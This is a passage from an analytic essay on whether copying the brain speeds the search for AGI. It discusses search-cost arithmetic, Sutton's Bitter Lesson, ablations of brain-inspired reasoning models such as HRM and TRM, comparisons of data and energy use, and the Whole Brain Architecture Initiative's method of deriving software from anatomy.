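He argues for premise 2 by comparing the properties in pairs. For example, a system could connect every word to the right object and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone moved the object, so it would have grounding without causal reasoning.

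Premise 1 is the hardest to defend, because humans are the only general intelligence available to study and many human features may be accidental. Bakshi admits this, and says the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for grounding and causal reasoning. He also concedes that the strong claim that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent goes beyond the evidence. Some of the other items are doubtful too. A castaway, for example, takes part in no institutions but is still generally intelligent. Bakshi could reply that the castaway grew up among institutions, but that would show only that they are part of how people become intelligent, not that every intelligence must have them.

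Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. A child's height and weight don't reduce to each other, but better food can increase both. Similarly, one improvement in training might make a model better at both mathematics and controlling robots.

To his credit, Bakshi makes predictions that could prove him wrong. One is that no single advance will bring proportional gains in physical tasks and abstract reasoning within one generation of models. He writes that, up to early 2026, advances in language models had not led to advances in physical control. The autumn results contradict that as a general rule, since Playground attributes the recent acceleration in robot control to two general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They don't quite refute the prediction, because Bakshi requires the same model to make gains of similar size on both kinds of test without task-specific training.

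Bakshi's argument also doesn't make AGI depend on biology. He bases premise 2 on Fodor's argument from multiple realizability. If emotion and the ability to form goals can also have different physical bases, a machine might have them too. Bakshi says explicitly that he isn't arguing AGI is impossible.

### Intelligence and consciousness

People often combine these arguments with the separate argument that only living things can be conscious. Researchers define intelligence for AGI by what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it feels like anything to be that system. Roli and colleagues distinguish the two, and say that an organism can choose between actions without being aware of anything.

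In John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle held that nobody in the room understands them. Even if he was right, the lack of understanding doesn't make the answers worse. Similarly, if only living things are conscious, a robot could still mend a leaking pipe, though it would feel no satisfaction.

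To show that a lack of consciousness would limit what machines can do, someone would have to name a task that only a conscious system could perform and explain why. Researchers could then test machines on that task. A mouse can probably feel pain but can't learn algebra, so consciousness isn't enough for general intelligence.

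## Whether copying the brain makes the search for AGI easier

A machine may not need a living body or a brain's wiring to be generally intelligent, but copying the brain could still be the quickest way to build one. Yamakawa relies on this idea, the search argument, to justify his milestone. Hassabis and colleagues and Zador and colleagues supply its premises:

1. The space of possible designs for an AI system is vast.
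2. Very few of those designs would be generally intelligent.
3. The human brain is one that is.
4. Researchers can learn enough about the brain to tell which of its features make it intelligent.
5. Developers who try only designs with those features will therefore reach AGI sooner.

Hassabis and colleagues say that working designs for AGI are probably rare, but nobody has counted them. Past failures are weak evidence that they are rare, because a good design can fail for lack of computing power or data. Networks much like those of the 1980s began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, once developers had faster chips and over a million labelled pictures.

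Premise 4 is the weakest. Zador and colleagues want developers to reuse the results of evolution's long optimisation, but evolution selected brains for survival, so not every feature of a brain contributes to its intelligence. They accept that the greatest challenge is to work out which details of the brain's circuitry and chemistry matter and which an engineer can ignore. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, also favours learning from the brain, but points out that neuroscientists can describe a neurotransmitter in great detail while knowing very little about what the brain computes and even less about the procedures it uses, which are what a developer would most like to copy.

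### When a narrower search pays

Suppose developers try designs at random, a fraction *p* of the designs work, and each trial costs *c*. They need 1/*p* trials on average, so the expected cost of finding a working design is *c*/*p*. The table uses invented numbers to compare a search of all designs with a search of brain-like ones.

| Search | Designs that work | Cost of a trial | Expected cost |
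|---|---|---|---|
| All designs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Brain-like designs, cheaper trials | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Brain-like designs, dearer trials | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 |

If working designs are 100 times as common among brain-like designs as among designs in general, searching only the brain-like ones saves effort only if each trial takes less than 100 times as much effort as an ordinary one. A brain-like trial could easily take more effort than an ordinary one, because researchers have to study the anatomy, turn it into software and check that the software matches. Nobody knows the real value of either ratio, or even which is larger.

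Developers learn from each failure and build on each success rather than searching at random, which makes the brain less useful as a guide. If every trial let them rule out half of the remaining designs, they would need about 20 trials to find one design among a million and about 14 to find one among 10,000. The advantage would then disappear if a brain-like trial cost about one and a half times as much as an ordinary one. Real research lies somewhere between random search and this repeated halving, since developers learn something from a failed design but can rarely rule out half of the alternatives.

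Copying the brain narrows the search, but if researchers copy the wrong features, the remaining designs may not include one that works, however long they search.

Zador and colleagues also use evolution to decide what to build first. Because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought is very recent, they infer that most of the work towards AGI lies in matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. They would measure progress towards animal abilities with an "embodied Turing test". So far AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. In 2026 language models were doing research mathematics, but none could get a simulated humanoid up off the floor by controlling its joints directly. The time evolution took to produce an ability seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer.

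### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against copying the brain comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built into their programs what they knew about the problem or about how people solve it, which helped for a while. Then simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook these programs by using far more computation. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

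Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. Methods that can use more computation improve as the price falls, while knowledge built in by hand stays the same. He concludes that developers should build in only general methods of discovery and let the machine find the rest.

Cheaper computing can reverse the earlier result. Suppose a trial in the brain-like search costs 50, with 10 for computing and 40 for laboratory work, while a trial in the general search costs 1, all for computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of the general search falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000, but the cost of the brain-like search falls only from 500,000 to 410,000. Developers who chose the brain-like search to save money would then pay about four times what the general search would cost.

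Sutton's examples are mostly about knowledge of a subject, such as chess strategy or the shape of the vocal tract. A learning rule copied from the brain would instead be a general method that could use more computation. Sutton also notes that the successful vision networks kept convolution, which engineers based on the visual cortex. The Bitter Lesson is therefore a stronger objection to rebuilding the brain region by region, as Yamakawa proposes, than to looking for its learning rule.

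### What the aircraft comparison hides

The inventors of the aeroplane learned a good deal from birds, even though, as people often point out, aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, published a book on bird flight in 1889. Wilbur Wright saw that birds regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers steered their aircraft by twisting its wings with cables, though they didn't base its engine or propellers on birds.

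Orville Wright later compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because you notice what matters only once you know the trick. His comparison fits one use that Hassabis and colleagues see for neuroscience, confirming that a method developers already have is worth more work. It also supports the doubts about premise 4, since someone who doesn't know the trick may copy the wrong thing.

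Flight and intelligence also differ in two ways that matter to the comparison. The Wrights could measure the lift of a small model wing in a wind tunnel within minutes, so their trials were cheap and informative. AI developers have no comparable way to measure whether a small system would become generally intelligent if they enlarged it. An aeroplane also succeeds partly because its task is narrow, whereas an AGI would need a wide range of abilities. An aeroplane carries passengers much faster than any bird could, but it can't land on a twig or feed itself. An engineer who wanted a machine that did everything a swallow does would probably have to study swallows very closely.

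### Copying the functions and leaving the machinery

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, would take even less from the brain. Page argues that biology can offer AI the functions that brains evolved to perform, but not their neural design. He identifies six basic operations that any system must perform if it is to adapt and survive:

- Arouse sets how much energy to spend.
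- Orient picks out the inputs that matter.
- Valence judges whether something is good or bad for the system.
- Position locates the system and the things around it.
- Boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Attune adjusts the system in the light of what it meets.

Page started the list by asking what an amoeba could do. He kept an operation only if it was necessary for survival, appeared in separately evolved lineages, had lasted through evolution and was not a combination of other operations. He dropped escape, for example, because it combines judging that something is dangerous, locating it, attending to a way out and finding the energy to run.

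Page suggests that some familiar faults of AI systems may come from missing operations. One is prompt injection, in which a model follows a hostile command hidden in a web page or document it reads. This does look like a failure to separate the system from its surroundings.

The list takes little work to use, since nobody has to map any neurons, but it narrows the search very little. An amoeba performs all six operations and is nowhere near generally intelligent. A programmer who knows that a system needs Valence must still choose among countless possible procedures. Page's criteria select what is necessary for survival, and a machine that an operator powers and repairs may not need all of it. Page's approach keeps *c* low but may hardly raise *p*. Copying the brain's anatomy could raise *p* much more, but at a much higher *c*.

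### Convolution and experience replay

Convolution is the best historical example of a search made easier by copying the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one place and angle, while others respond to an edge at one angle anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a neural network on this plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989.

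A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture. A layer that connects every point of a 100-by-100 picture to every point of an equally large output needs 100 million weights, while a convolutional layer that processes one 3-by-3 patch at a time needs nine. The training program therefore has far less to search through, and a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect the same edge anywhere.

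Engineers kept the cortex's computation but did it more efficiently by sharing one set of weights across positions, which real neurons can't do because those in different places have their own connections. Zador and colleagues blame the gap of several decades on the lack of researchers trained in both fields, though slow computers must have had a lot to do with it.

In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a transformer with hardly any built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images, although it did worse with fewer. This is what Sutton would expect, and it suggests that an idea from the brain, such as convolution, is most valuable when data and computing power are scarce.

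Experience replay, which helped DeepMind's network learn Atari games, is a less certain case. Hassabis and colleagues trace it directly to theories of how the hippocampus and neocortex share the work of memory. They explain that successive moments in a game are very similar, so a network that learns from them in order can become unstable, and that mixing in old moments prevents this. But Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay in 1992, three years before the best-known version of the theory appeared, and an engineer could find the statistical reason it works without studying the brain.

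Both techniques show that useful ideas can come from neuroscience, or at least agree with it. How much time neuroscience saved is unknown, since nobody can rerun the history of AI without it.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers can test a recent design more directly with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of the system and measure how much its performance changes. If a brain-inspired part is responsible for the system's success, the system should do much worse without it.

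Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network called HRM that uses three features of the brain. Brain regions form a hierarchy, the higher ones work more slowly than the lower ones, and signals loop back between them. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning, with internal states *z*_L and *z*_H:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*), at every step

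*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L), once every *T* steps

Here *x* is the puzzle, and *f*_L and *f*_H are the fast and slow networks. The fast network runs for *T* steps while the slow one stays unchanged. The slow network then uses the result to update its state and gives the fast one a new starting point.

HRM has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, such as its weights, while large language models have billions. It was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM learned from about 1,000 examples and scored 40.3%, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

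ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, then analyzed the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of the same kind of puzzle, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's without any special tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

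Most of the gain came from an outer loop, in which the model feeds its work back into itself and revises it. A single round of revision added 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Wang and colleagues can claim some biological inspiration for the loop too, since they compare their training method to the brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs. But ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design, had a similar loop.

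ARC Prize also found that HRM's generality is seriously limited, because it can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training set. The model receives only the new grid and an identification number when it solves a puzzle, not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. When the team trained it only on the examples from the 400 puzzles in the evaluation, it still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from training on those particular puzzles.

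### A smaller model without the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objected that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. Her replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has one two-layer network instead of HRM's two larger ones. She reinterpreted *z*_H as the model's current answer and *z*_L as its working notes. The network repeatedly updates the notes, then uses them to improve the answer.

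With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that it won first place among the 2025 papers. The ablations used very hard Sudoku puzzles, 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing.

| Version | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
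| TRM with HRM's shortcut for training | 5 million | 56.5% |

Splitting the network in two, as in HRM, made TRM slightly worse. HRM's training shortcut reduced accuracy much more. HRM sends errors back only through the last step of each module, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues also defended this as more plausible for a brain, which is unlikely to store a full record of its past activity. When Jolicoeur-Martineau sent the errors back through a whole cycle of updates, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points.

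*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly concludes from later analyses of HRM that the model's gains may come largely from repetition rather than hierarchy. Imitating the brain may have helped Wang's team find a good general design, but other researchers improved on it by dropping the details meant to make it brain-like.

### The strongest results of 2026

The same company's next model gives the two-speed design more support. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model in 46 hours on 16 chips for about $1,500. Its scores were competitive with open models two to seven times its size, which had used 96 to 432 times as much computation. This result, which came with ablations, is probably the year's strongest for a brain-inspired design.

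Wang and colleagues made three changes. They trained the model on questions and answers to predict only the answers, instead of all the text. They let it read each question as a whole, so that early words could take information from later ones. And they replaced the transformer with a fast module and a slow module. The table shows the effect of adding each change in turn, with the same amount of training computation. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the other two are mathematics tests.

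| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts all the text | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Predicts only the answers | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Also reads each question as a whole | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| Also has fast and slow modules | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The brain-inspired modules added about 8 points on MMLU, while the other two changes, which didn't come from neuroscience, added nearly 13. The modules still help, but their contribution shrinks to 4 points when compared with a transformer that has three times as many parameters and the same computing budget. Unlike in the Sudoku tests, separate modules did better than a shared one, which became unstable at this size.

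The comparison with other companies' models is less fair than these ablations. HRM-Text's training data includes a good deal of synthetic text, much of it from larger models, which were trained on trillions of words. HRM-Text therefore benefits from computation that isn't counted in its training compute. Also, no one has shown that the gain lasts in a model hundreds of times as large.

In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) present a model that can handle new puzzles, unlike HRM. They call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative", and it borrows sparse activity and a memory that keeps changing as the model reads. BDH-CQ updates its memory after each of a puzzle's examples and needs no identification number for the puzzle. With 150 million parameters, it scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. It sorted up to five coloured bars by height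 almost perfectly, but sorted eight correctly in only one of 24 tests. The company keeps the details of the design secret, and its paper reports no tests with the brain-inspired parts removed, so outsiders can't tell how much those parts contributed.

A more direct way to use the brain is to train models on recordings of its activity. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) added small modules to existing models that handle sound and video, after first training the modules with labels based on human brain networks. The control modules had the same size, structure and later training, but started from random values. On tasks unrelated to the recordings, the brain-trained modules did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. They also had an extra stage of training on audiovisual questions, so part of the advantage may come from that training rather than from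 the brain data. The result is still unusually good evidence that brain data can help, though the gain was modest.

### Whether brains learn from less

Supporters of brain-inspired AI often point out that people learn from far less data than machines do. A person hears about 100 million words by adolescence. Among the models compared with HRM-Text, Qwen3.5 has the largest training set, at 36 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). That is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what a person hears by adolescence. HRM-Text's training set contains 40 billion different tokens, or about 300 times what a person hears by that age.

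A child also learns from the senses. By Yann LeCun's rough estimate, a four-year-old has received about 115 trillion bytes through the optic nerves, which carry around 2 megabytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. At four bytes a token, Qwen3.5's training text comes to about 144 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child and the model have received similar amounts of data.

But visual data doesn't fully explain how children learn language from so few words, because most children who are blind from birth still learn to talk at about the usual age. They have hearing and touch, but those carry much less information than sight, so the brain's advantage in learning language seems real.

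Some of that advantage must come from evolution, which makes a newborn brain very different from a network with random weights. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it could hold at most 750 megabytes. That is less than half the size of HRM-Text's weights, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. This supports the search argument because it suggests that whatever makes children such good learners has a fairly short description. But the genome describes how to grow a brain from living cells, and nobody knows how to translate that into a learning procedure.

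The gap also narrows when we compare an adult with a trained model. An adult who learns a new card game in ten minutes already has decades of experience, and a language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in the text it is given. But the adult will probably remember the game next month, while what the model learns this way is usually not stored in its weights.

### Whether brains use less energy

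Zador and colleagues attribute the brain's low power use partly to how rarely its neurons fire. A neuron uses far more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and a typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Most AI chips, by contrast, multiply long lists of numbers whether or not those numbers matter to the answer.

Overmann compares the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that a cluster of AI computers needs. But such a cluster serves many people, so it makes more sense to compare the energy needed to produce one capable system. The figures for HRM-Text and Qwen3.5 in this table are estimates that assume a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts and both training runs were equally efficient.

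| System | Energy |
|---|---|
| Human brain, from birth to age 20 | 3.5 megawatt-hours |
| HRM-Text, one training run | 0.9 megawatt-hours |
| Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, one training run | About 400 megawatt-hours |
| GPT-3, from 2020, one training run | Over 1,000 megawatt-hours |

Training HRM-Text took about as much energy as a brain uses in five years, though the model is far less capable than a five-year-old in most ways. That figure leaves out the larger models that wrote some of its training text. Training the small Qwen model took the energy that 110 brains use in twenty years. The biggest models need far more, but their makers rarely publish the figures. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

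The comparison with the brain changes when it is based on the energy needed to do a task. BDH-CQ takes 0.85 seconds of one chip's time per puzzle. At the chip's full power of about 700 watts, that is roughly 600 joules, which a brain uses in 30 seconds. Because the model solves fewer than a third of the puzzles, each correct answer takes about as much energy as a brain uses in 100 seconds, which is not obviously more than a person would need. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app, which runs on a large language model, used 0.24 watt-hours, or as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. An agent that works for hours uses far more, but so does a person working for hours, and the whole body needs about five times as much power as the brain alone.

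Some of the savings that developers claim for brain-inspired designs are still theoretical. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) credits an earlier spiking language model with using less than a fortieth of the energy of standard arithmetic, but this figure was calculated rather than measured on a working machine. A small network can also need more computation than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models like TRM save parameters by reusing them, which does not reduce computation proportionally. HRM-Text does about four times as much computation in each pass as an ordinary transformer of its size.

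The brain may be a better guide for machines that run on batteries. *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a planning system from Graz University of Technology that imitates the hippocampus. The system builds a map of how things are related, generates several routes to a goal and improves them step by step. It can find its way through a space and assemble structures from blocks, reportedly using far less energy than large networks. Its developers intend it for uses such as robots and self-driving cars, and don't expect it to replace language models.

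Wack (2026) argues in *Beyond scaling* that the need to save energy also shaped the human brain's design. Human neurons have fewer ion channels, the pores that let electrical signals pass, than expected from a pattern found in nine other mammals. Wack thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections, and sees a parallel in AI, where moving data between chips now uses a lot of energy. If so, computer designers may have reason to study the brain's solution, though unlike evolution they can also build more power stations.

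Efficiency matters to the search argument mainly because it affects the cost of a trial. If an idea from the brain makes trials cheaper and working designs more common, narrowing the search to designs that use it is bound to save money. HRM-Text provides a hint of this, since a small laboratory can afford many experiments at $1,500 each. But in its ablations, larger gains came from changes to the training method that had nothing to do with the brain. Cheap trials of small models also help the search for AGI only if what works in them works in much larger models.

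## The whole-brain architecture method, step by step

HRM and the models that followed it copy a few features of the brain, but the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative wants to copy the entire layout and has published probably the most explicit plan for doing so. The plan depends on a brain reference architecture (BRA), which describes brain anatomy in a standard form for software developers and includes hypotheses about what each part computes. Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering well, so Yamakawa has neuroscientists write the BRA and programmers build from it without having to read papers about the brain.

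### Modules that learn

Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) describe the hypothesis behind the plan in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*. Under this hypothesis, the brain combines modules that machine-learning algorithms can each model, so people could build a machine with human-level or greater abilities by combining those algorithms the way the brain combines its modules.

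This could be wrong if the brain's abilities come from activity spread over so many regions that no region has a job anyone could describe separately. Yamakawa admits that taking a brain apart as if it were an artefact might not work, but replies that evolution has often given its mechanisms a purpose. It could also be wrong if the modules are real but fail to work together in software, for example because nobody knows how to train them all at once.

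Yamakawa calls his smallest unit, the group of near-identical neurons, a uniform circuit. It is at the mesoscopic level, between whole organs and the insides of cells. He chose it because a neuron can chemically recognise which type of neuron is sending it signals, but can't tell members of the same population apart. A programmer can therefore treat the population's output as one named input, such as the animal's current speed, to a function.

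### Two diagrams of the same region

A BRA has two main parts. One is the brain information flow (BIF), a graph of the anatomy that is not tied to any task. Its nodes are circuits, and its links are the bundles of nerve fibres that carry signals from one circuit to another. A node can be a single uniform circuit or a much larger one that contains many of them, such as the whole visual cortex. The graph also includes the number of cells, the chemicals they use to signal, and the species the data came from.

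The hypothetical component diagram (HCD) shows what each part might compute. In software engineering, a component diagram uses boxes for the parts of a program and labelled links for what they pass to one another. In an HCD, every box must also correspond to a circuit in the BIF and every link to a connection. The diagram is hypothetical because the brain may not work that way, and one circuit can have several competing HCDs.

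The team later added a third diagram, which breaks a large function down into smaller ones until each is simple enough for a single uniform circuit. Yamakawa (2022), in *BRA Data Preparation Manual*, gives examples from the amygdala, a region involved in fear, such as controlling how a learned fear fades and, more narrowly, keeping the animal free of fear. Designers enter all this in a spreadsheet, which reports an error if a part sends its output along a route that the anatomical data don't support.

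### From anatomy to function in three steps

Neuroscientists usually work out what a circuit does by recording its activity and looking for a match with something in the outside world. This is how they found place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The method works less well for most of the brain, where activity mixes many kinds of information. Yamakawa's alternative, structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID), starts from the wiring, which researchers know for far more of the brain.

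1. The designer records the anatomy of a region and its surroundings in the BIF, decides exactly where the region begins and ends, and chooses its top-level function, the job it does as a whole. The designer also checks that at least one component diagram could do that job with the region's inputs and outputs.
2. The designer breaks the job into smaller ones in as many ways as possible and assigns them to the region's circuits. Each way is a candidate HCD.
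3. The designer rejects the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and attaches the surviving functions to the anatomy.

For example, if a region has four populations of neurons and its function consists of four smaller jobs, there are 24 ways to match them. Suppose only one population receives signals from outside the region and only one sends signals out. If researchers can tell which job needs the input and which produces the output, only two ways remain, and an experiment might decide between them. In a region with ten populations and ten jobs, the same two clues would leave 40,320 ways. How well SCID works therefore depends on how many such clues researchers have.

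In 2020, Ayako Fukawa and colleagues used SCID to produce its first diagram, which concerned path integration: keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements, as you might when crossing a dark room. They used the method to identify which part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, does this.

### The basal ganglia as a learning program

Yamakawa illustrates the BRA with the basal ganglia, which help animals choose actions. The diagram is based on a form of reinforcement learning called actor–critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, the actor chooses what to do, and both learn from the same error signal.

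| In the brain | In the component diagram |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the matrix, the larger part of the striatum | Action-value calculator, which estimates how much reward each action will bring |
| Dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra | Error calculator |
| The dopamine they release in the striatum | Reward prediction error |

This is the temporal-difference learning error, δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), which compares what the animal gets and now expects with what it expected a moment ago. Suppose a monkey sees a light come on at an unpredictable time, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the monkey corrects its estimate of the light's value by half of each error. Before the light comes on, the monkey expects nothing.

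On the first trial the light means nothing to the monkey, so the juice is a complete surprise. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the light predicts juice, so its appearance produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The monkey now partly expects the juice, so the error when it arrives falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | Light's value afterwards |
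|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, with no juice | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. At first they respond to juice, and later to the signal that predicts it. If the expected juice doesn't come, they fire less than usual. These findings are the main reason for treating dopamine as a prediction error.

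The monkey can also use the same signal to learn what to do. Suppose it has two levers, and expects a reward of 0.5 from the situation and from either lever. It pulls the left one and gets juice worth 1, so the error is 0.5. If it again corrects by half the error, the left lever's value rises to 0.75, and the monkey will pull that lever more often. In the brain, the equivalent would be a change in the strength of connections to neurons in the matrix.

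A programmer could build this system from the component diagram without knowing about dopamine. But the example makes SCID look easier than it is, because neuroscientists had worked out the theory long before and Yamakawa adapted the diagram from earlier work. The real basal ganglia are also more complicated than the diagram, which sends one error signal everywhere. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis* (Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa, 2025) describes pathways from the striatum to dopamine neurons and back, through which control may pass from a part that pursues goals to a part that runs habits.

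### A harder case in the cortex

The neocortex has much the same six layers almost everywhere, so a correct diagram of one small patch could be useful for a large part of the brain. In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues tried to produce one using connections from seven earlier publications. They proposed that the patch performs dynamic Bayesian inference, which means updating a belief about something that changes over time.

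Suppose you thought a moment ago that there was an 80% chance the cat was behind the sofa, and you know it stays where it is 90% of the time. The chance it is there now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Then you hear a rustle, which is 60% likely if the cat is there and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance rises to (0.74 × 0.6) / (0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 90%.

Yamauchi and colleagues assign each part of this calculation to particular neurons. Neurons in layer 4 supply the evidence from the rustle. Layer 3 predicts whether the cat has moved, and one type of neuron in layer 5 combines that prediction with the earlier belief to give the 74%. Another type in layer 5 gives the 90%, with inhibitory neurons doing the division. One type in layer 6 gives the single best guess, that the cat is behind the sofa. The diagram is specific enough that researchers can test these assignments by recording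 from each layer.

### Building the software

Programmers begin with stubs, simple stand-ins that follow fixed rules and don't learn. Once the whole system runs, they replace the stubs with learning parts one at a time. In the basal ganglia example, the action-value calculator could start as a fixed table that always gives the left lever a higher value, and a neural network could replace it later. Several parts learning at once are hard to control, and adding them gradually makes it easier to find which one is causing trouble.

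This produces a separate program for each task, and no program can use what another has learned. Yamakawa therefore plans to merge parts that correspond to the same brain region. For example, a program that navigates a building and another that remembers where something frightening happened might both have a part modelled on the hippocampus. Developers could keep whichever version is more faithful to the brain, or write a new one that combines the advantages of both.

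The BRA makes it easy to see which parts to merge, but merging them could still be hard. One program might store places as coordinates and the other as a list of landmarks, and the rest of each program would be written for its own format. Yamakawa's team has started by merging the descriptions. Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, presents a BIF that joins the hippocampus to the amygdala, and hopes to use it to build a robot that takes emotion into account when it chooses a route.

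Taniguchi's group has put a model based on the hippocampus into a robot. The model located the robot better than conventional models did, and it could recover when someone picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere. The result is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from following the anatomy.

Taniguchi usually builds such models as probabilistic generative models, which describe how hidden causes, such as the robot's position, produce what its sensors detect. These models can't contain loops, but the brain has many. Taniguchi therefore uses some connections to generate predictions and others to infer causes from the data, and lets some signals take effect only at the next moment. As a result, the software's structure is an interpretation of the anatomy rather than a direct copy.

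### Four tests of fidelity

Yamakawa uses two measures of how brain-like the software is. Adequacy is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience, and fidelity is how well the software agrees with the BRA. He proposes four tests of fidelity, which the basal ganglia example can illustrate.

| Test | What developers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | Whether the parts and connections match the BIF | The error calculator sends its output to the action-value calculator |
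| Functional similarity | Whether each part behaves as the HCD says it should | The error falls to zero once the juice is predictable |
| Activity reproducibility | Whether each part's activity resembles recordings from the brain | The error signal has the same timing as dopamine neurons |
| Performance | Whether the whole system can do its tasks | It learns to pull the better lever |

Yamakawa also suggested deliberately damaging the software and comparing the result with a brain injury or mental illness. *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025) includes such simulated lesions in a new framework for building and testing the software. For each uniform circuit, developers can choose either a detailed spiking model or an ordinary neural network, which is less realistic but needs less computation.

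### The roadmap and what exists in 2026

Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four milestones, and none of them appears to be complete.

| Milestone | Progress |
|---|---|
| A BIF for almost the whole brain | Under way, with data from about 250 papers in one database by the 2023 report |
| HCDs for almost the whole brain | Diagrams of separate regions, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the layers of the cortex |
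| Integrated software for almost the whole brain | Models of single regions, such as the robot's hippocampus |
| A search for AGI designs that runs and tests this software, with constraints that change as neuroscience progresses | Waiting for the software |

The figure of 250 papers comes from KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, the public record of a Japanese government grant that runs until March 2027. Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". In November 2025 Taniguchi still listed scaling up and linking his robots to the initiative's roadmap among the challenges ahead. The work continues, and Yamakawa's *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, a call for nominations from April, announced an eleventh symposium for later in the year.

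Slow progress doesn't prove the method is wrong. The grant is 74 million yen (roughly half a million US dollars) over almost five years, a tiny budget for describing an entire brain.

According to KAKEN, the team used language models to extract anatomical data from the 250 papers, and was developing ways to judge how trustworthy the data were. Reliability matters because a designer might reject the correct diagram in step 3 if the database were missing a real connection. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) describes this database as a step towards automating the development of brain-inspired software.

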